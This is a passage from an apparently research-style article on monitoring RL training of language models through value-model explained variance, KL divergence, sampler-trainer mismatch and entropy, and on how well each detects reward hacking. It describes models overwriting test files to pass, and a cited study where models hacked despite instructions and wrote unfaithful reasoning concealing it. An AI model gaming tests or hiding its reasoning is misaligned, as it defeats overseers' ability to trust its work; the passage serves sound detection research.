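At low rates, EV falls mainly because the prompts are becoming more alike, and an out-of-date value model has little effect. With 256 rollouts, EV in this example has a standard error of about 0.06, so a single step's measurement could not distinguish a drop from 0.64 to 0.61 from noise.

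The old predictions are also a worst case, because PPO retrains the value model after every batch. In Li and colleagues' run, the average prediction started at −5.5 and matched the average return within about 20 steps. Suppose a value model lags 20 steps behind the invented hacking curve from the previous section. At step 150, when 7.6% of rollouts hack, the average error would be about 0.02, roughly equal to its standard error with 256 rollouts. The error would peak at about 0.12 near step 210, after the exploit had taken over. Reading 50 rollouts at step 150 would work much better, because it would almost certainly reveal the exploit.

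This suggests that when a behaviour spreads gradually, value model error signals the change as it happens rather than in advance. The error could be a better signal if a behaviour appeared in many rollouts within a few steps, but there would then be little time to act on any alarm.

The individual predictions could be more informative than the summary. Once the value model has learned that an exploit earns reward, its prediction should jump at the tokens where the exploit happens, such as the command that overwrites a test file. *CVPO* (Jia, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens with the highest average predictions in a maths run, which were mostly mathematical terms. In a coding run, the same list might include the name of the test file. This would help to identify a change, but only after the exploit had earned enough reward for the value model to learn it.

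### When nearly every rollout passes or fails

EV divides by Var(G), which is p(1 − p) for pass/fail returns with pass rate p. This variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so small prediction errors affect EV much more at the higher pass rate.

Suppose all prompts are equally hard and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes P_A = 0.01. EV is then −0.04 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about −1 at a pass rate of 0.99.

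The number of failures in the batch also changes by chance. With 256 rollouts and a 99% pass rate, a step has 2.6 failures on average. EV is about −2.6 in a step with one failure and about −0.5 in a step with five. Roughly one step in 13 has no failures, so Var(G) is 0 and EV is undefined. These swings don't reflect any change in the policy or the value model.

The same thing happens when nearly every rollout fails, as is usual before a policy learns a long task. A sensible fix is to pool returns and predictions over several steps, plot Var(G) next to EV, and ignore EV when Var(G) is below a preset minimum.

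EV can also be high in a failed run. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of PPO on open-ended programming problems. In one version, EV came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed. This can happen because a collapsed policy can be very easy to predict.

### Using EV to switch baselines

Pan and colleagues use EV to decide whether the value model is helping. A baseline is meant to reduce noise in the policy's updates, but bad enough predictions add more noise than they remove. In their analysis, the advantage has variance R + P_A with the value model as the baseline and R + P_B with the batch's average return. The value model is therefore the better baseline when P_A < P_B, which is equivalent to EV > 0.

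They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. Explained variance stayed near or below zero for about 150 steps. During this time, the gradients were unusually large, and the success rate was low and unstable.

This could have been a coincidence, so they also took a policy and value model that had finished training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid without falling into holes. They trained both for 150 more steps with random noise added to every prediction. Performance got steadily worse as the noise increased, and the policy collapsed completely when the noise had a standard deviation of 10.

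That shows that bad predictions harm the policy, but not that anything special happens at an EV of zero. The average prediction was only about 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 already lowers EV by about 4, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 lowers it by about 400. Performance fell gradually across that range.

Two changes that reduced the noise made learning faster and more stable. One experiment replaced the value model's predictions with the average return for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake. Another trained the value model alone for 200 steps before the policy's first update.

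Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO) uses the value model as the baseline when explained variance is above zero and the average return otherwise. Among thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, zero worked best on both tasks tested. With higher thresholds, training went well at first but later collapsed. Lower thresholds slowed learning because the value model's early predictions were inaccurate.

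| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31% | 16% | 60% |
| FrozenLake | 61% | 23% | 68% |
| WebShop (finding and buying a product online) | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| Competition maths | 37% | 38% | 42% |

The figures are each method's best validation score during training, on 32 prompts with 16 attempts each. The Sokoban result is large enough to be convincing, but the maths result is weaker because four percentage points is little more than one problem out of 32.

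On three of the tasks, EVPO used the value model more often as training went on. On FrozenLake this trend reversed around step 80, when the policy stopped improving. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policy had entered a difficult region where the value model's predictions temporarily got worse. This is the best hint in their results that EV can help detect problems during a run, but it is only one case, and EV changed at the same time as the policy stopped improving rather than before it.

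EVPO's theory is about the true EV, but its rule uses an estimate from a small batch, and Pan and colleagues give no bound on the estimation error. They also didn't test EVPO with learned reward models or with rewards for intermediate steps. EVPO keeps training the value model even when it isn't using it, so it takes as much memory as PPO.

The published formula computes EV from rollouts on one prompt, while the Sokoban plot pools all 128 rollouts in a step. A pooled EV above zero means that the value model predicts returns better than a single average for the whole batch. GRPO uses a separate average for each prompt, which is a much stronger baseline. In the worked example, a value model that predicts only each prompt's pass rate has a pooled EV of 0.64, but GRPO can already estimate that rate from the prompt's group of rollouts.

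How high EV needs to be also depends on how the predictions are used. *Knowing When to Ask* computes the advantage of each segment of a response as the change in the value model's prediction from one segment to the next, so errors in individual predictions matter more. This method consistently beat ordinary PPO only when EV was above about 0.60. A 7-billion-parameter model reached that level at around step 100, and a 3-billion-parameter model at around step 150.

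### Bias at the start of training

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest case of a value model problem that precedes a failure. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with long written reasoning. With standard PPO settings, its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced this to the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. The value model copied from it therefore predicts values that are too low at early tokens. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 throughout a response, but the value model predicts 0.2 near the start and 0.5 near the end. Early tokens then get an average advantage of +0.3 and late tokens get 0, regardless of the response's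 content. The policy learns to favour tokens that come early, so its responses get shorter.

A second problem came from λ, a PPO setting that controls how much the advantages and the value model's training targets rely on the value model's own later predictions. At λ = 1, the value model learns from the actual return. At the usual 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end, falling to about 0.006 (0.95^100) after 100 tokens. In a response of several thousand tokens, the value model therefore learns almost entirely to match its own predictions, including their errors.

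Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, changes PPO in two ways. It trains the value model on responses from the fixed starting policy before RL begins, and it uses λ = 1 for the value model while the policy keeps a lower λ. On the AIME, a US competition exam, plain PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO scored 35.8%. Pretraining the value model without separate λ values gave 29.4%, and both changes together gave 41.9%.

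Pretraining the value model for longer helped only up to a point. After 100 steps of RL, policies whose value models had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value model overfitted in the longest run. They advise pretraining until value loss and explained variance are both low, though they presumably mean that explained variance should be high.

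A team can easily detect the starting bias before the policy's first update by sampling some rollouts and plotting the average of return minus prediction at each token position. A line that starts well above zero and falls towards the end shows the bias that shortened the responses. EV computed at one position would miss this bias, because a shift that is the same for every rollout has no variance. The check gives warning before the responses shorten, but the shortening is a failure of the optimiser, not a new behaviour.

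*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, keeps both fixes and also adjusts the policy's λ to response length, setting it to 1 − 1/(αl) for a response of l tokens. With α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 at 1,000 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. These and several other changes raised the AIME score from 5 to 60, and none of the runs crashed.

That stability didn't carry over to every task. Zhou and colleagues tested PPO, a nearly complete version of VAPO and other variants on programming, maths and search tasks, and each collapsed on at least one. They attribute the collapses to prompts with highly variable returns. The value model's gradient contains both its prediction error (δ) and the noise in the returns (ε). As the predictions improve, noise makes up more of the gradient, so a few noisy prompts can dominate an update. EasyPPO gives these prompts less weight, trains the value model on responses cut off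 at the length limit as well, and uses smaller batches to limit the effect of outliers. It never collapsed in three repeated programming runs, while the strongest of the other methods collapsed in two. Its EV rose steadily, while EV in the other methods swung sharply.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the policy's updates are too large and noisy. In their records, 23 of 29 runs with several updates per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 with a single update. All 25 runs that made one update on at least 1,024 rollouts were stable. Both explanations could be right, since Zhou and colleagues' maths and programming runs made a single policy update per batch of 512 rollouts, and Li and colleagues' single-update failures all had 256 or 512.

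All this work is meant to make value models accurate on the kind of responses the policy already produces. Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, ask whether the predictions generalise to new reasoning paths, but they don't test it. Such generalisation matters a lot for early warning, because a new exploit or skill is a path the value model hasn't seen.

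### Evidence on value model error as a warning

No published experiment seems to have tested whether value model error rises before reward hacking begins or a new skill appears. The argument that it should rise, and the estimate that it would rise too late, are inferences from the formula. Deng and colleagues did test their forecasts of when hacking begins. On new training recipes, a simulator fitted to smaller runs predicted the median onset with a relative error of 11.3%.

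The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who froze a trained value model and used its prediction at the end of each response as the reward. The policy could therefore get a higher reward by raising the prediction without solving the problem. They measured true accuracy with an automatic answer checker that played no part in training.

When the raw prediction served as the reward, the policy exploited the value model's tendency to score short responses higher. Responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points. The average prediction went from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true pass rate, so the average error was an obvious sign of the exploit in this run.

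Another run used a reward corrected for response length. AIME accuracy rose from about 21% to 29% and then fell to 16%, while responses got longer until nearly all hit the length limit. This time the value model's average prediction stayed within 0.075 of the true pass rate for all 257 steps, and entropy barely changed. The value model ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly less well, with its ROC-AUC falling from 0.968 to 0.932.

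The best indicator of the damage was how often the policy repeated its answer, which anyone reading the responses would have noticed. The answer appeared an average of 1.8 times per response at the start, 4.1 times at peak accuracy and 68 times by step 250.

In a third run, a warning sign appeared before training began. Li and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and only 0.7% of them finished. EV on responses generated under this limit was −0.49, and the average prediction was about 0.4 too high from the first step. The pass rate on training problems then rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 49% to 39%. They had also tried a check that took less compute, cutting longer responses down to 1,024 tokens. This gave an EV of +0.55 and would have missed the problem, so EV should be computed on rollouts generated under the run's actual settings.

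These experiments favour the signal more than an ordinary PPO run would. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with true correctness, while a normal run compares them with the proxy reward. Their value model was also frozen, so its errors could accumulate. In a normal run, the value model would learn to predict that overwriting the tests earns a reward of 1, and the error would shrink while the hacking continued. Even so, the average error revealed one exploit but not another.

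### A substitute for GRPO runs

A GRPO run has no EV, but its groups of rollouts are enough to estimate P_B and R at the start of the response. The ratio P_B / (P_B + R) is the share of reward variance that lies between prompts, which is also the EV a perfect value model would get at the first token.

With n rollouts on each prompt, the calculation is:

- W = the sample variance of rewards within each group, averaged over prompts
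- B = the variance of the group means
- P_B ≈ B − W/n
- Between-prompt share = P_B / (P_B + W)

The W/n correction matters because group means differ by chance even when all prompts are equally hard. With 8 rollouts per prompt, omitting the correction would give a share of about 0.11 when the true share is 0. In the worked example, W is 0.09 and B is about 0.171, so P_B is 0.16 and the share is 0.64. When the new behaviour reaches half of all rollouts, the share falls to 0.21.

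The calculation needs raw rewards, because GRPO's advantages average zero in every group and would make B equal to 0. Some GRPO variants discard groups in which every rollout got the same reward. The calculation should include those groups, because dropping them removes the easiest and hardest prompts and makes the share look too small.

The share can fall or rise when an exploit spreads. It falls if the exploit works on every prompt, because their pass rates become more alike. It can rise if the exploit works on only some prompts. For example, if every prompt has a pass rate of 0.3 and the policy finds an exploit that raises it to 0.9 on the half with an editable test file, the share goes from 0 to 0.375. An alarm on this quantity should therefore trigger on changes in either direction.

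Ordinary learning also changes the share. *RAGEN-2* (2026) tracked rewards during a Sokoban run and found that the rewards within each prompt became more uniform late in training. If some prompts always pass and others always fail, W goes to 0 and the share goes to 1. If nearly all prompts pass, P_B and W are both close to 0 and the share becomes as unstable as EV. It's therefore better to plot P_B and W separately as well as the share.

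PPO runs can also use the between-prompt share if they sample more than one rollout per prompt. If EV at the first token and the share fall together, the prompts have become more alike and the value model is still accurate. If EV falls well below the share, the value model is out of date or was never accurate. In the worked example, the old predictions had an EV of 0 and the share was 0.21, so retraining the value model could reverse part of the fall by raising EV from 0 to 0.21.

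## Measuring drift from the starting model

Only PPO runs have a value model, but any run that keeps a copy of the starting model can measure how far the policy has moved from it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL rises whether the policy is learning to cheat or to solve problems, and an exploit can spread while adding less KL than ordinary learning does. KL is better for detecting gibberish output or numerical faults in the training software than for detecting cheating.

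### KL per token and per response

At each position in a response, the policy π gives every possible next token v a probability π(v), and the starting model gives it π₀(v). The KL divergence at that position is a sum over all tokens:

KL = Σ π(v) × log(π(v) / π₀(v))

The KL divergence is 0 when the policy and the starting model assign the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose the starting model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, and the policy now gives the first one 90% and the second 10%. The KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

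The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over responses that the policy writes. Some software logs this sum and some logs the average per token, so it's worth checking which one a chart shows. A KL of 0.02 per token adds up to 6 nats over a 300-token answer and 200 nats over a 10,000-token one.

KL is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it mainly reflects new behaviour. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* says that a penalty on this KL punishes the policy for putting probability where the starting model would not. Dropping a behaviour adds little KL. If half of the starting model's responses admitted some uncertainty and the policy stops doing this completely, the KL can be as low as log 2, or 0.69 nats.

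### Estimating KL from samples

An exact calculation needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, so most software uses only the token the policy sampled. Let r be the starting model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) explains the common estimators, called k1, k2 and k3. The table shows their results for the two-token example, with a small drift (the policy picks the first token 55% of the time) and a large one (90%).

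| Estimator | Formula | Small drift, exact KL 0.0050: mean and standard deviation | Large drift, exact KL 0.37: mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0.0050 ± 0.0998 | 0.37 ± 0.66 |
| k2 | (log r)² / 2 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.28 ± 0.34 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 | 0.37 ± 0.67 |

k1 is unbiased but very noisy when the drift is small. It would take about 40,000 tokens to measure the small drift to within 10%, and the average over a small batch can come out negative, although true KL never is. k3 is also unbiased, and it needs only a couple of tokens for the same precision. k2 has a bias that is negligible for small drifts and substantial for large ones.

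The low variance that often leads people to prefer k3 disappears when the drift is large, as the table shows. k3 can also spike. Suppose the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has cut it to 0.001. If the policy still samples that token, r is 500 and k3 is about 493. In a batch of 100,000 tokens, this one token would add about 0.005 to the average. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports rare, extreme spikes of this kind in k3, while k2 stayed smooth. A one-step spike may therefore come from the estimator, which can be checked quickly by comparing k3 with k2 at that step.

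A KL estimator that is good for monitoring can be bad for training, because the update depends on the estimator's gradient when KL is part of the training objective. *KDRL* (2025) points out that k3 has an unbiased value but a biased gradient, while k2 has the reverse. GRPO puts k3 in its loss, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), so the gradient of its penalty doesn't quite match the direction that would reduce the true KL.

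*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes an estimator that is also unbiased and never noisier than k1. It computes the exact KL at each position the policy reaches, instead of estimating it from the one sampled token. The extra memory seems worthwhile if a team wants to detect small changes in KL.

### Mismatch between the sampler and the trainer

All of these estimators assume that the tokens came from the policy whose probabilities go into the formula, an assumption that is usually slightly false in practice. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 still gives a positive number on any other tokens but no longer estimates KL.

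Most training systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate trainer. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The KL between the two sets of probabilities should stay near zero throughout a run, whereas KL to the starting model should grow. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this mismatch from the change that each update makes to the policy. PPO's clipping limits that change but doesn't correct the mismatch.

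A mismatch between the inference engine's probabilities and the trainer's can ruin a run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had four GRPO runs that learned steadily until their gradients suddenly exploded, and none of the usual fixes helped. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the mismatch can cause such failures. It compares vLLM with an inference engine built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly, in otherwise identical runs. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. The matched run kept improving and reached 0.75.

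Some evidence suggests that the mismatch grows before a collapse. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100%. With BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before getting worse. The mismatch consistently grew before an algorithm collapsed, and it stayed bounded in the stable algorithms. Qi and colleagues call this a potential early-warning signal, though they didn't measure its accuracy as an alarm. Switching to FP16, a format with finer rounding, made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller and stabilised training.

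Drift estimates can look normal in a failing run if they leave out the sampler's probabilities. In a GRPO run that used vLLM instead of the zero-mismatch engine, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, yet k1 and k3 looked almost the same as in the stable run. Both had been computed from the trainer's recomputed probabilities for the sampled tokens. When the researchers used the sampler's probabilities instead, both estimators rose noticeably.

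Averages can also hide a severe mismatch in a few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that such a mismatch, even in one token, often triggers the collapse. The sampler might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while the other tokens in the response differ by about 0.001. The largest gap in each batch, or the number of tokens whose gap exceeds some limit, is therefore worth logging as well as the average.

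Researchers disagree about whether the numerical error grows during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it depends on where training has moved the weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) found that it stayed roughly constant in their runs, while the mismatch caused by the sampler using older weights than the trainer grew. They trained for only 40 steps so that they could take measurements before a collapse, so the numerical error could still grow later in a run.

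Their experiments also show that KL can miss problems caused by lag. Some runs collapsed without any sign in the KL measured on the old sampler's text, probably because an outdated sampler doesn't produce the text on which the new policy fails. The effective sample size was a better indicator. It estimates how many equally weighted samples the batch is equivalent to after its tokens are reweighted to correct for the lag. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correction stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half. The measure is therefore useful for deciding when to update the sampler, but it gave no advance warning.

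### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

The best-known attempt to relate KL to reward hacking is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the proxies with PPO and tracked the gold reward.

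Gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. With d as the square root of KL, this formula fitted the curves well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation drags it down. Setting the slope, α − β log d − β, to zero gives the peak:

log d = α/β − 1

The KL at the peak is d², or e^(2(α/β − 1)). Since α/β is in an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a long way. If α is 1, the peak is at 7 nats for β = 0.5, at 20 nats for β = 0.4 and at 106 nats for β = 0.3. Depending on β, a run at 20 nats could be well past its peak, at it, or well short of it.

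α and β also depend on the setup. Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, so their peaks came later, and more training data for the proxy also helped. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, used far less KL than PPO to reach the same gold reward. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

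A team therefore has to fit the curve to its own setup, which requires measuring true quality at several values of KL. With those measurements, the team can also watch for true quality to level off, so the curve helps only if it can predict the peak from early data. Gao and colleagues succeeded at this kind of prediction for best-of-n, where a formula chosen on data up to 6 nats held up to 10. For PPO, they chose the formula after seeing the full curves.

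Within a single run, KL also closely tracks the number of training steps. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew at a nearly constant rate. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, because gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. They suspected that this result was sensitive to training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL, so the effect may vary between setups.

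*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. It found that the same formula fits when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In its theory, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, would justify only about 6 more nats. The experiments fit the theory well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a slightly different formula fit almost as well, at 0.990. The experiments also selected among responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. PPO uses much more KL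 for the same gain, so these budgets probably don't carry over to it directly.

All of these results concern learned judgements of quality, which get less reliable as responses become more unusual. An exploit such as overwriting a test file works equally well at any KL, so there is little reason to expect the same curve.

### What an exploit costs in KL

The cost of an exploit is easy to work out. Divide all possible responses into those that contain the exploit and those that don't, and suppose the policy changes only how often it picks from each group. If the exploit's share of responses goes from q to p, the KL per response is

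KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Any other change to the responses adds to the drift, so the formula gives the minimum drift needed to reach a rate of p. The table uses a starting rate of 0.16%, the rate of the word "Tuesday" in Prime Intellect's keyword experiment.

| Share of responses with the exploit | KL per response (nats) | KL per token, for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0 | 0 |
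| 2% | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 6.4 | 0.02 |

These KL increases are small enough for sampling noise to hide. If the log ratio between the trained and starting models varies across responses with a standard deviation of 5 nats, an average over 256 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.31 nats. That is as large as the entire KL increase from an exploit that appears in 10% of responses. A mismatch between the sampler and the trainer could hide even more. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks with a mismatch KL of around 0.013, in which reward collapsed around step 20. If that figure is per token, it comes to 3.9 nats over 300 tokens, which is more than the increase from an exploit that appears in half of all responses.

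KL is also a coincident signal, meaning that it rises along with the exploit rather than before it. On the invented hacking curve used earlier, the exploit has added about 0.5 nats of KL by step 150, when 7.6% of rollouts hack, and 4.3 nats by step 200, when half of them do.

The same arithmetic shows why a KL penalty may not prevent hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard objective, in which the policy maximises its expected reward minus a coefficient times KL. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/coefficient), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an exploit that starts at 0.16% earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the KL per response, the best policy hacks 97% of the time. Limiting hacking to half of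 the responses would take a coefficient of about 0.155, and a penalty that strong would also hold back honest solutions that start out equally rare.

Honest learning also increases KL, for the same reason. If it raises the policy's pass rate on a prompt from 30% to 90%, the KL is at least 0.79 nats, more than twice that of the exploit at 10%. More generally, Aouad and colleagues proved that in their model the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL and σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses. A gain of two standard deviations therefore requires at least 2 nats. Real training usually produces more KL than the minimum, because updates also change wording and format in ways that don't affect the reward.

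KL should therefore work well for detecting hacks that alter most of the response, such as switching to repeated phrases or random characters, because hundreds of tokens each add to the total. It does a poor job of detecting hacks that depend on one decision, such as whether to overwrite a test file. It also misses hacks that were already common. If 30% of the starting model's responses contain some form of flattery, the policy can raise this to 100% with a KL of only 1.2 nats.

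For hacks that depend on one decision, the log ratios of individual tokens are more informative than the average. When an exploit has gone from 0.16% to 10% of rollouts, each hacking rollout has an extra log ratio of about 4.1 nats, mostly on the few tokens where the policy commits to the exploit. Sorting rollouts by their largest token-level log ratio could put these rollouts near the top while the average still looks normal. Rollouts with new, legitimate techniques would also rank high, so someone would still have to read the top rollouts to tell which are hacks.

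### Evidence from training runs

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training a small Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward that depended only on how close each summary's length was to 20 characters. In this run, KL did become high when training failed: less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the policy began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Despite the title, this was a collapse rather than reward hacking as the term is used here, because such long outputs scored badly.

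The later steps of the KL chart were misleading on their own, because they showed a low, steady KL even though the policy was broken. Once every response had the same length, all the advantages were zero, leaving only the KL penalty to optimise. Training quickly pulled KL back to about 0.05, where it stayed while the reward remained flat.

Hacking has also emerged in some runs despite a KL penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute replicated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments on open models. They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most of the penalty coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).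 In a wider sweep on a 32-billion-parameter model, with coefficients up to 0.1, hacking appeared faster and more consistently when the penalty was low. The penalty therefore seems to slow hacking and sometimes prevent it, but a team can't assume that a run with a penalty is safe.

A KL penalty might also make hacking harder to notice. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the penalty's coefficient. Hacking rates were similar, but with a coefficient of 0.02 the model's written reasoning was much more often unfaithful. For example, it would work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then hack anyway. One possible explanation is that reasoning about the hack would change many tokens, while the hack itself changes only a few, so the model minimizes the penalty for hacking by leaving its reasoning as it was. They don't claim that the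 penalty caused the difference, because they haven't repeated the comparison with more seeds. If it did, a stronger penalty would keep KL low and also remove clues that someone reading the rollouts would look for.

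## Watching entropy

Entropy measures how much randomness the policy has left. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't require a copy of the starting model. A sharp fall in entropy is good evidence that the policy is exploring less, but weak evidence of reward hacking, because learning a hack and learning a correct method can lower entropy by the same amount.

### Entropy over four tokens

At each position in a response, entropy is a sum over all possible next tokens:

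H = −Σ π(v) × log π(v)

Suppose only four tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. If one token has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. The exponential of the entropy can be read as the effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

Training software reports entropy as an average over the tokens in a step's rollouts. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) cites earlier findings that a small minority of high-entropy tokens mark the points in a response where the policy commits to one approach or another. Because these tokens are few, the average could stay fairly steady while the policy stops taking one of the approaches at an important point.

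### Why training lowers it

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for how one update changes entropy at a given position:

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Here η is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage of token a, and the covariance is over the tokens the policy might sample. This version applies to the natural policy gradient, an idealised update. For the ordinary policy gradient, π(a) × A(a) replaces A(a). Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely under the policy earn more reward, and rises when rare tokens do.

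For example, suppose the policy picks token X 90% of the time and token Y 10% of the time. If X leads to a return of 1 and Y to a return of 0, the baseline is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is +0.20, so entropy falls. If the returns are swapped, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.20, and entropy rises.

The first case is more common because a trained language model's preferred tokens are usually the better ones. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance during a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model. It stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

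Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, work out the effect of each sampled token on entropy. A token counts as common here if −log π(a) is below the entropy at that position, and rare if above.

| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most of the tokens a policy samples already have high probability, so rewarding good rollouts mostly makes likely tokens likelier, which lowers entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Final entropy was 0.015 when they trained without the negative-advantage tokens and 0.88 when they trained without the positive-advantage tokens.

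Studies disagree about how accurate the covariance formula is. Yu and colleagues found that it predicted the direction of the entropy change between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. Hao and colleagues found that Cui and colleagues' estimate had a rank correlation of at most 0.08 with the actual change in entropy, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues used the changes in the policy's raw token scores, whereas Cui and colleagues estimated those changes from advantages. The covariance therefore explains well why entropy falls, but it is a poor way to predict what the next update will do.

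### Predicting a plateau

Cui and colleagues also found that entropy and accuracy moved together in a regular way. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200. This curve fitted the results:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Entropy can't fall below zero, so accuracy has a ceiling of b − a.

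Suppose a team measures an accuracy of 0.16 when entropy is 1.0 and 0.34 when it is 0.6. Solving for the two constants gives a ≈ 0.2 and b ≈ 0.7, which predicts the rest of the run:

| Entropy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

By the time entropy reaches 0.1, only two percentage points of improvement remain. The team could then stop the run or change its settings instead of spending compute on a long plateau.

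Cui and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on the Qwen2.5 models by fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicting the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on programming. The forecast is more impressive than the curve's fit, because accuracy and entropy both changed quickly and then levelled off, and a smooth curve with two free constants would probably fit most such pairs.

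The curve could also serve as a crude alarm. If reward climbs past the predicted ceiling, the policy has probably found a new skill or an exploit that was absent from the early steps. The alarm would come late, because the new behaviour would already have to be common enough to raise the average. It is also untested for exploits, since Cui and colleagues chose tasks with automatic checks to avoid reward hacking. They add that other researchers have seen different entropy patterns, so the relation may not be universal.

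### Accuracy without an entropy cost

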